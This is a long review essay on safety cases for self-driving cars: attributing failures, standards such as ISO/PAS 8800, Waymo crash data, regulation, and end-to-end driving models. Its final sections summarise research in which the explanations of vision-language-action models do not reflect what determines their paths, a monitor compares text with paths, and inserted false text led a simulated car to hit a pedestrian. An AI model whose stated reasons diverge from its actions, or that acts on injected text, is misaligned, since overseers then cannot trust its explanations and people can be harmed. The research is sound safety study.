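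| Claim | What developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G2, specification | They have defined the inputs, the requirements and the model's known limits well enough | A list of the buses and lights in the ODD, and a permitted miss rate |
| G3, data | The data represent the inputs, and the labels are accurate | Images of every type of bus in rain and low sun, with lit and unlit lamps labelled correctly |
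| G4, design | The type of model, its training and the safeguards around it suit the task | A check across several frames, because a flashing lamp is dark half the time |
| G5, performance | Tests confirm the requirements | A low enough miss rate on buses that the developers held back from training |
| G6, operation | Monitoring and updates deal with weaknesses that appear in use | A review of every passed bus, and proof that an update has not made other detections worse |

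The specification claim includes the model's limits so that the rest of the car can compensate for them. If the detector can't read a bus's lights beyond 60 metres, the planner has to slow down for every stopped bus until the car is within that range. Burton and Herd suggest supporting this claim with standard vocabularies for describing traffic, lists of known triggering conditions and observations from the road.

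A measure that strengthens one part of the data claim can weaken another. For example, synthetic images of school buses come with correct labels, because the program that draws a lamp also records whether it is lit. But the images may not look enough like real buses.

Doubts about one claim also affect others. Developers often add a monitor that warns of unfamiliar inputs, which is one of the safeguards under the design claim. To test the monitor, they have to know which inputs are unfamiliar, and that requires a sound definition of the input space. An incomplete description of traffic, which is open-context uncertainty, therefore undermines a safeguard in the branch for learned components. Burton and Herd trace the problem back to the specification claim and suggest simpler requirements, a more restricted environment or more observation in the field.

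They also grade the doubts about each piece of evidence on a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The lower two levels concern randomness and statistical precision, and the upper two concern whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone understands the processes behind it. A measured miss rate of 1% with a narrow margin of error leaves little doubt at the lower levels. But if nobody knows whether the buses in the test resemble those in the city, much doubt remains at the upper levels, and a larger test with the same buses would not reduce it.

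### What a wrong attribution costs

Suppose a robotaxi fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses and wrongly drives past ten of them. In eight cases, the software recognised the flashing lights, but a rule against holding up buses allowed the car to proceed. Waymo's school-bus recall involved a similar rule. In the other two cases, the detector missed the lights.

If the engineers blame the detector for all ten, they may spend months collecting images of buses. Even if retraining halves the detector's misses, the total falls only from ten to nine. Adding the missing requirement that staying stopped takes priority over clearing the way would have reduced the total to two. Retraining also invalidates part of the old evidence on data, design and performance.

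The opposite mistake, changing the rule when the detector is at fault, is just as serious. If the detector had missed the lights in eight cases, a stricter rule would not have helped in any of them, because the software applies the rule only when it detects that the lights are flashing.

Attributing a problem to the wrong source can also make the safety case look stronger than it is. After the retraining, the developers can present more images and a better test score, and both support valid claims about the detector. But the gap in the requirements remains, and the new evidence may make a reviewer less likely to look for it. A company that blames the problem on events nobody could have foreseen may not look for a repair at all.

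Retraining isn't always the best answer, even when the engineers have identified the right component. Burton and Herd describe a cycle of collecting data, training, testing and analysing failures. If several rounds don't produce enough evidence, they advise the team to renegotiate the requirement with the engineers responsible for the whole car. For instance, adding a second way of recognising buses might allow a higher miss rate for the camera's detector, so a change to the wider system would address an AI-specific weakness.

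### How far to separate the work

Nolte and colleagues want to keep the sources of risk separate but share the early analysis. Their best argument is that carmakers have to satisfy several standards at once, and a single description of hazards and required behaviour can serve as the starting point for all of them. Engineers can then trace the reason for each later requirement, down to the labels in a dataset. When the car fails, they can trace the failure back to the first step that went wrong. This tracing still has a gap because, as Nolte and colleagues concede, researchers have yet to find out how measures of safety for a whole car translate into measures for a neural network. The paper also illustrates the method only with the hypothetical pedestrian between parked cars.

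Others want a dedicated life cycle for AI components under ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm fear that learned components will otherwise escape scrutiny. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a malfunction by the severity of the harm, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. For 18 of the 36 possible combinations of ratings, the standard requires only ordinary quality management. Some developers wrongly conclude that a component with one of these ratings cannot be dangerous, but it may still have a hazardous functional insufficiency. For example, driver assistance software may wrongly permit hands-off driving.

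A separate life cycle for AI would force developers to examine the problems specific to it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) summarises ISO/PAS 8800 as covering AI-specific hazards, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring while the car drives. A conventional software review would miss much of this because the decisive choices are in the data, not the code.

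However, Abbaspour and colleagues' example also supports a shared analysis. ISO 21448 was enough to identify the hazard, and a hand-written program that misjudged the road would have created the same hazard. Their proposed remedy, using different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD, would help in either case. The AI-specific part of their analysis is the search for a hidden flaw in what the network had learned.

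In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Werling and colleagues at BMW separate the least, distinguishing learned components from others only where necessary. They explain that separate frameworks worked for driver assistance because a simple limiter can prevent violent steering, which ISO 26262 covers, and an attentive driver can correct a gentle drift. Developers can therefore check on the road that such drift is rare enough, as ISO 21448 requires. Without an attentive driver, the same perception software must be extremely reliable in terms of both faults and performance. Using two frameworks then duplicates work and leaves gaps where each team thinks the other is responsible. Werling and colleagues expect a leaner process to be safer because it is less complex.

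They can point to a car that regulators have approved, which neither of the other groups offers as evidence. But that car drives itself only in motorway traffic jams, where the open context is much narrower than in a city.

Chen and colleagues, a team from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divide the safety case differently again, into requirements, testing and the period after release. Within each part, they look for gaps under six headings that manufacturers use to find the causes of defects: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Dividing the case this way makes it harder to forget a stage of the work. But the omission of one type of bus could appear in all three parts, so engineers would still need to trace where it began.

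Despite their different terminology, these groups all start from requirements for the whole car and accept that learned components need additional evidence. They disagree about whether a separate AI process catches more problems than it creates. Nobody seems to have tested this by developing the same vehicle both ways, so the choice rests on engineering judgement. BMW's approach looks attractive for a small team with one narrow product. A company that retrains its networks every few weeks has more reason to keep the evidence about them in a separate branch, because it will have to renew that branch far more often than the rest.

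### What Waymo's crash figures can show

Passengers and pedestrians may not care how a company organises its safety case if its cars rarely hurt anyone. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% less frequent. The table gives crashes per million miles on surface streets.

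| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Airbag crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes, human benchmark | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.32 | 1.93 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.24 | 2.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.23 | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
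| All | 271.3 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurers' research institute IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), insurance claims for injuries were 92% less frequent for Waymo than for the general driving population.

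Outcome data have an advantage over any scheme for classifying uncertainty because they include harm from causes that nobody has thought of. Injuries count whether they result from a gap in the training data or in the requirements, and gaps that injure no one do not count. Outsiders can also check the figures without access to the software.

Waymo says that its crash record measures a benefit compared with human drivers, but that it must decide whether a release is "safe enough" before deployment, so it doesn't treat the record as a substitute for a safety case. To make this decision, the company tests each new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria for three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation. It uses a separate analysis, the safety case, to examine whether this process is adequate. The three layers do not correspond to learned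 and hand-written parts, because a learned model can affect the architecture as well as the behaviour.

Teoh and colleagues also warn against equating a lower crash rate with safety. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Almost half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Fatal crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. Human drivers in the study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about six. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

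### After a software update

Waymo's comparison combines all its software releases because each release alone would have too few crashes, so it is weak evidence about the newest release. From the end of March to the end of June 2026, the fleet drove roughly 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would drive 17 million miles in a little over four weeks and have about five airbag crashes at its average rate, or about ten if an update doubled that rate.

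Suppose engineers raise an alarm when they count ten or more such crashes in that period. If the crash rate had not changed, chance alone would set off the alarm about 3% of the time, which is tolerable. But if an update doubled the rate, the alarm would miss it 46% of the time. Serious-injury crashes would be useless here, because the expected number would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4.

The total number of crashes can also fall while one kind of crash becomes more common. If an update prevented 20 collisions at intersections and caused five new ones with cyclists, there would be 15 fewer crashes overall, which would be a reason to keep the update. To prevent the five new collisions, engineers would need to know their cause, which the total does not show. It might be a retrained detector or a rule about passing distance.

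Sorting crashes by type gives a few clues to their causes. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. In Teoh and colleagues' study, the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. The driver behind may have been inattentive, or the Waymo may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Engineers need the car's recordings to determine which happened.

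Many failures never enter the crash figures. Waymo's closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 are an example, and the comparison excludes freeways anyway. Violations and near misses are more frequent than crashes, so engineers can use them to detect a bad update sooner. But even with a reliable count of school-bus passing violations, engineers would know only that something is wrong. They would still have to decide whether to retrain the detector or change a rule.

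### In a new city

A company has no crash record in a city where it has not driven. Waymo argues that good results in several cities increase confidence in its process for approving its cars, and therefore in their safety in the next city. The figures give this argument some support. Human drivers' rate of airbag crashes is more than twice as high in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates in all five areas are between 0.23 and 0.32. But Waymo notes that none of these cities gets much snow, so their crash records provide no evidence about driving in snow.

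Local evidence accumulates slowly. Waymo's cars have been on Atlanta's streets since 2025 (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*), but Waymo (2026) first included the city in its comparison with human drivers the following June. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, and a 15% chance of having none, so the absence of these crashes alone proves little. Crashes in which an airbag deployed provide stronger evidence, since Waymo's cars had about 2 and the human benchmark predicts 24.

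Waymo's crash figures in Austin show how misleading early data can be. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers there, based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Over the 21 million miles Waymo had driven in Austin by June 2026, it had 90% fewer airbag-deployment crashes than the benchmark.

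Insurers often have to set a price before they have enough local data, so they combine a little local experience with more experience from elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method, called credibility weighting, to automated vehicles. Suppose a fleet has three airbag crashes in its first 2 million miles in a new city, after a long record of 0.29 per million miles elsewhere. If the old record counts as much as 10 million local miles, the combined estimate is (2.9 + 3)/12, or 0.49 crashes per million miles. If it counts as much as only 1 million, the estimate is (0.29 + 3)/3, or 1.10.

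The right weight depends on how much the new city differs in ways that affect the car. Someone has to judge whether its traffic contains unfamiliar scenarios, and whether the training data cover its signs, vehicles and weather. Attribution is meant for making these judgments, so outcome data cannot replace it here.

With a safety case that separates the sources, developers can also see which parts to reopen after different changes:

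| Change | Reopen first | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector in the same city | Data, design and performance of the learned component | Whether the planner relied on properties of the old detector |
| Same software in a new city | ODD, hazards and required behaviour | Whether the training and test data cover the new conditions |
| New camera | Faults and sensor limits | Whether networks trained on the old camera's images still work |
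| New rule about school buses | Required behaviour and planning | Whether perception and prediction supply what the rule needs |

Every row has a second step because no branch is independent of the others. Taking the steps in order still saves work. For example, retraining a detector does not change the local law on school buses, so the developers can keep that part of the analysis.

### The requirements that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to others

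ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers guidance on building and testing an AI component, but they must already have the requirements for the whole car. Nolte and colleagues point out that the standard's AI safety life cycle begins only after somebody has analysed the system's safety and written these requirements. Werling and colleagues similarly object that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to have already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, although the existing standards do not explain how to do this for cars without an attentive driver.

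The older standards have the same gap. ISO 26262 takes the intended function as given and covers deviations from it. In Werling and colleagues' example, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction if nobody has required the car to slow down for potholes. ISO 21448 does address the intended function, and it suggests breaking down a risk limit for the vehicle into limits for its components. But it barely describes the simulations and statistical methods developers need to do this.

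Suppose the car is allowed to wrongly pass one school bus in 100,000. Engineers have to divide this allowance among sensor limits, detector errors, bad rules and mistakes by remote assistants, and none of these standards sets the shares. If the detector gets half, it is allowed to cause one wrong pass in 200,000 encounters. This rate can't be used directly as the neural network's error limit per image, because the camera takes many images of each bus and misses in successive images are rarely independent.

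A component standard can reasonably leave this calculation to others, because the same detector could serve a shuttle at 20 km/h and a robotaxi at 60 km/h, which need different miss rates. But a team could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and present the result as proof that the car is safe, when the detector has only met a requirement that nobody derived properly.

### What counts as AI

A developer who wants a separate branch for AI also has to decide what belongs in it. The definitions in standards and law differ, as applied here to a hand-written rule that keeps the car stopped while a bus's lights flash:

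| Document | A system or model counts as AI if it | The hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions | Probably not AI |
| ISO/IEC 22989, a general standard on AI terms | generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have set | Arguably AI |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge" | Not AI |

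Nolte and colleagues consider the definitions of AI in the AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989 far too broad. People set the objectives of almost any control software, and any sufficiently complex set of rules could be said to infer decisions from its inputs. Under these definitions, a developer would have to apply the AI process to nearly the whole car, and the separate branch would lose its purpose.

The criticism is stronger for ISO/IEC 22989 than for the AI Act. Recital 12 of the Act, which explains the definition, excludes systems that only carry out operations according to rules defined solely by people. It includes systems that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, as does the definition in ISO/PAS 8800. The two definitions may therefore lead to similar results for most parts of a car.

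Any definition leaves borderline cases. For example, an engineer might write a braking rule by hand and choose its threshold by trying hundreds of values on recorded drives. Human knowledge does not completely define that threshold, but anyone can read the rule. For a safety case, it is more useful to ask whether the behaviour depends on data in a way that engineers can't check by inspection. If it does, they need evidence about the data, however they classify the software.

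### Laws that apply to the vehicle

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle law. An authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to vehicles covered by the type-approval regulations. The Act's detailed duties for high-risk AI, such as those on training data, documentation and human oversight, therefore do not directly bind the maker of a type-approved robotaxi. However, the European Commission must take these duties into account when it adopts further rules under vehicle law for AI systems that serve as safety components. Those rules could make evidence about learned components a condition of type approval.

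The UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, emphasise the behaviour of the whole system. Their central requirements, a safety case and monitoring in service, apply whether engineers wrote the driving software by hand or trained it.

US federal law has no procedure for approving an ADS before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and demand recalls afterwards. NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies to vehicles above a certain level of automation, as Teoh and colleagues describe, whether or not they use machine learning. Companies have no similar duty to report mileage, which makes it hard to hold them accountable for their outcomes.

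Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is also neutral about technology. Its test is whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, without a person monitoring the drive. The safety principles under the Act must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a more demanding comparison than the average driver in Waymo's figures.

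None of these regimes explicitly requires the AI-specific branch of a safety case, but developers may still need it. Product laws typically require them to follow the state of the art, which, as Nolte and colleagues explain, can include standards and research as well as industry practice. Loba and colleagues expect courts to re-examine a manufacturer's safety argument after a crash. If a network failed to detect a school bus, a manufacturer with no evidence about its training data could struggle to show that it had taken enough care.

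## What happens to the separation when driving is learned end to end?

In a modular driving system, engineers can trace a failure by checking perception, prediction and planning one at a time. End-to-end driving removes some or all of the boundaries between these modules. One neural network takes in sensor data and outputs a planned path, and developers train it as a whole, usually to match recorded human driving. A vision-language-action (VLA) model adds a language model, so it can read instructions or write a short explanation, such as "Slow down for the cyclist ahead", before it outputs the path.

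Several companies have described such systems. Chen and colleagues, whose team includes Wayve engineers, report that Wayve's AV2.0 uses a single network for all driving tasks. According to the abstract of its talk *Developing safe and scalable automated driving systems with end-to-end AI* (ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference, 2025), Wayve is putting the approach into practice and addressing safety "without relying on traditional rules-based methods". The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has its own end-to-end model, which Ma, Zhou and colleagues used in *CorrectAD* (2025) to test a method for correcting planning failures. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a VLA model, Alpamayo-1.5, that researchers can download and experiment on. Waymo's foundation model is a mixed case, since it outputs objects and predictions as well as driving actions.

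If a safety case has a separate branch for learned components, an end-to-end network moves most of the driving software into that branch.

### What engineers lose

Engineers trace failures in a modular driving system partly by replacing the perception output with a correct description of the scene, but a single end-to-end network may have no such output to replace.

The missing boundary also rules out some pre-release tests. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, they corrupted the information passing from perception to control. Missed objects, blind regions and delays each made collisions significantly more likely. The method works with any sensors and perception software, but it needs a point where perception ends and control begins.

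Some end-to-end networks do have intermediate outputs. UniAD, a common baseline, outputs detected objects and predicted movements along with its plan. But the planning part of such a network can also use internal signals that these outputs don't show, so a correct bounding box around a pedestrian doesn't prove that the pedestrian influenced the plan. Correcting a wrong box might also leave the plan unchanged.

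Without a separate detector, engineers also have no obvious place for a component requirement such as a maximum miss rate. If the network's only output is a path, its requirement becomes almost the same as the car's, which is to choose a path that hurts nobody. Burton and McDermid left such systems out of the framework in their white paper for the University of York (2022), where they considered machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context.

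When only perception is learned, the training data define categories such as "pedestrian". In an end-to-end system they also define how to drive, and so replace part of the specification. This extends the entanglement objection from recognition to behaviour. If the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a network that imitates them well will too, although no requirement permits it.

Good driving can also leave gaps in the data. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that recordings rarely show a moving car that must brake for a stationary obstacle in its path, because human drivers usually avoid getting into that position. A network can therefore score well on recorded traffic without having learned what to do in that situation.

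### What they can still analyse from outside

Engineers can still start from the required behaviour, as recommended for any car by Nolte and colleagues, who suggest describing that behaviour in terms of behavioural competencies. Each competency combines an ability, an outcome and a required level of performance. Engineers can analyse the hazards in a scene before choosing exact speeds and distances, and testers can check a competency by watching the car.

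Chen and colleagues emphasise requirements in their safety case for AV2.0 because requirements determine the goals of training as well as development.

Engineers can also still check the recordings for sensor limits, because this step doesn't involve the network.

Misuse may become a larger problem, because some VLA models take instructions from passengers. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) examine SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in the CARLA simulator. They work out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. Their safety case has to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach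 its destination.

Engineers can write both requirements without examining the network's internals. But "turn left now" may be safe on an empty road and deadly at a junction, so the network can recognise the misuse only if it interprets the scene correctly. Yu and colleagues provide a structure for an argument about this, but they do not measure how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction.

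### Changing the scene instead of a module

Engineers who can't replace a module can change the network's input instead. Cercola and colleagues did this with Alpamayo-1.5, using pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. They then tested three possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
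|---|---|---|
| The network has no information about the obstacle | Train a simple decoder to detect the obstacle from the network's internal signals | The decoder almost always succeeds |
| The network can't generate a suitable stop | Penalise paths that touch the obstacle, without changing any weights | Only 14.5% of paths still touch it |
| The obstacle has too little influence on the path | Change or remove one input at a time | The car's recent speed has far more influence than the images |

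The last explanation fits best. In unusual scenes such as roadworks, removing the record of the car's recent movement changed the planned forward motion about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. In most recordings, recent speed predicts well what the human driver did next, so a network can learn to rely on it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) had already concluded that images had practically no effect on the plans of the driving model it tested.

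The car didn't correct the mistake as it got closer, either. In 24 scenes reconstructed from real drives, adding a stationary car raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five. Gentle braking of 1.4 m/s² or less would still have been enough when the obstacle was 8 to 24 metres away.

The failure in these experiments was in the learned system. The obstacle was visible and the vehicle had room to stop, so neither a sensor limit nor an unusual scenario explains the collisions. Training on more images of obstacles might not help much, because the network already represents obstacles. It needs training, or some other change, that makes its path depend on those representations.

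It is less clear how often this would happen in real traffic. CARLA's images differ from the real footage used to train Alpamayo-1.5. In recorded scenes from real roads, only 2.5% of planned paths touched a stationary object, although most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, for which the car had no need to brake. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tested the model in CARLA, at speeds up to about 31 km/h. In tests with a pedestrian or a stopped car on the road, the model stopped every time unless the researchers interfered with its reasoning. The failure rate evidently depends a lot on the test set-up.

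### Safety checks around the network

The penalty that Cercola and colleagues used as a test can also serve as a repair. Alpamayo-1.5 starts with random numbers and turns them into a path in small steps. If *x* is the unfinished path and *v*(*x*) the direction of change that the network calculates, an ordinary step of size Δ*t* gives

new *x* = *x* + Δ*t* · *v*(*x*).

The guided version also subtracts *η*∇*E*(*x*). *E* is a hand-written function that penalises paths that conflict with the obstacle, ∇*E* points in the direction in which that penalty rises fastest, and *η* sets the strength of the correction. In another 24 scenes, where the car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped ahead, the car hit that vehicle 13 times with the unguided model and never with the guided one.

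This result required the obstacle's exact position, which only a simulator can supply. Cercola and colleagues therefore tried decoding the position from the network's internal signals. At sites they had not used to develop the decoder, the share of paths that touched an obstacle fell from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% when they supplied the exact position. So the network contained most of the necessary information, at least for images of this kind.

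Other checks act on the finished command. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) compares each command with explicit traffic rules and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative, which raised task success by 15%. *DriveSafer* (2026) combines penalties during training with guidance while driving. It reduced catastrophic failures, meaning cases with a score of zero, by 48% on the NAVSIM benchmark.

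A hand-written check restores part of the lost boundary, because engineers can read its rules and test it separately. But it still needs information about what is on the road, and it gets this from the network, so it works only with networks that expose their information about the scene. If that information omits an unfamiliar vehicle, the check and the network can fail together. An independent radar would offer better protection, but it would bring back the problem of telling bridges from stopped cars. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that practical systems will need such runtime checks, and finds that the public evidence for end-to-end driving is still mostly benchmark results.

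### Foreground, background or weather

CorrectAD automates the cycle of finding failures and retraining. It looks for planned paths that would lead to a collision and uses the language model GPT-4o to classify the cause as foreground, background or weather. GPT-4o then describes the cause in more detail and specifies what training data would help. The video generator DriveSora produces scenes to match, and the developers retrain the planner on them.

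The three categories come from a small sample. Experts wrote explanations for 27 failures, and GPT-4o extracted 32 keywords from them. A clustering algorithm sorted the keywords into three groups, which GPT-4o then named. Nobody changed a scene to check whether an explanation was right.

After three rounds of retraining, UniAD's average collision rate on the nuScenes data set fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. Ma and colleagues also report that they corrected 62.5% of failures, but this is hard to reconcile with their case study, in which failures fell by 36%, from 22 to 14. Of the 16 failures left after the second round, 10 (62.5%) remained after the third, so the reported figure may describe the failures that remained rather than those corrected.

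The diagnosis seems to have contributed to the improvement. With generated videos but no diagnosis, the collision rate was 0.31%, the same as UniAD's original rate. This shows that GPT-4o's descriptions are useful for choosing training scenes, but not that they identify causes. A description that mentions rain is enough to select more rainy scenes, whether or not rain caused the failure.

In one published example, a failure occurs in the rain, and the experts' explanation and two by GPT-4o all mention a slippery road. But CorrectAD defines a failure by comparing the car's planned positions with the positions of other road users. The car never drove the planned path, so its tyres can't have lost their grip. The rain was a circumstance of the failure, but the slippery road can't have caused it.

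In ISO 21448 terms, "weather" is at best a triggering condition. The label leaves out the insufficiency that the rain exposed. Drops on the lens may have hidden the other vehicle, which would be a sensor limit, or the training data may have contained too few wet roads, which would be AI-specific. The planner might also have made the same mistake in sunshine.

Engineers could check this last possibility by removing the rain from the video and leaving everything else unchanged. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion: an object is an active cause only if the car would have behaved differently if the object had been absent for the preceding two seconds. DriveSora can already change the weather in its videos, so it might work for this test if it kept the rest of the scene the same. If the plan improved without the rain, engineers would still have to determine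 whether the problem was a gap in the data or a limit of the camera, as with the detectors that did badly at night.

Asking a model for the cause is less reliable. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on questions about what influences a car's behaviour. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not plan better paths in changed scenes.

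### Do the stated reasons drive the car?

A VLA model's explanations of its own manoeuvres can help investigators attribute a failure only if the text reflects what determined the path. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models generate text and path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. If such a model wrote "Keep going, the lane is clear" just before hitting someone, an investigator could not conclude from the text alone that it had not recognised the person.

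A match between a model's text and its driving is little evidence that the meaning of the text guides the driving. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found that the VLA model ORION's driving usually matched its text, and that the text influenced the planned path, but not through its meaning. They took an explanation that had made the car brake and inserted it throughout another drive, which shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling the explanation's words had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

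Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted warnings about a car although the road was empty, the model travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. They consider the size of this effect an upper bound, because unfamiliar simulated images probably made the model rely more on text.

Other experiments found that the reasoning had much less influence on the planned path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), hiding the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that generates the path slightly improved planning. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways in front of the car, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the length of the planned path changed by only 0.41 metres.

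In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report results that help reconcile these findings. They edited models' explanations for real driving scenes and measured how far the planned path moved on average. The figures for text exclude the shift that rewording alone caused.

| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | AutoVLA |
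|---|---|---|
| Delete the explanation | 0.01 m | 0.67 m |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.10 m | 0.44 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.48 m | 0.11 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.60 m | 0.04 m |
| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.64 m | 0.26 m |
| Blank the cameras instead | 3.28 m | 2.58 m |

Without an explanation, Alpamayo-1.5 plans nearly the same path from its images and speed history. A false explanation shifts the path. The explanation can therefore influence the path without being the usual reason for it. In AutoVLA, by contrast, the presence of text matters more than its content.

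Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's stated direction with its planned path. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155, about half, for Alpamayo-1.5. The comparison may understate how often Alpamayo-1.5's plans match its stated directions, because it uses the end point of the path. A car that moves slightly left around a truck on a road that bends right could still end up on the right.

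A monitor could compare the text with the path while the car is driving and raise an alarm if they disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the text often refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check "yield to the cyclist", the monitor has to know where the cyclist is. ORION would also often pass such a check, even though the meaning of its text has little to do with its path.

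Developers can train a model to follow its explanations more closely, but then false explanations become more dangerous. In tests of Alpamayo-1.5, Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting the false statement that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the road. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.
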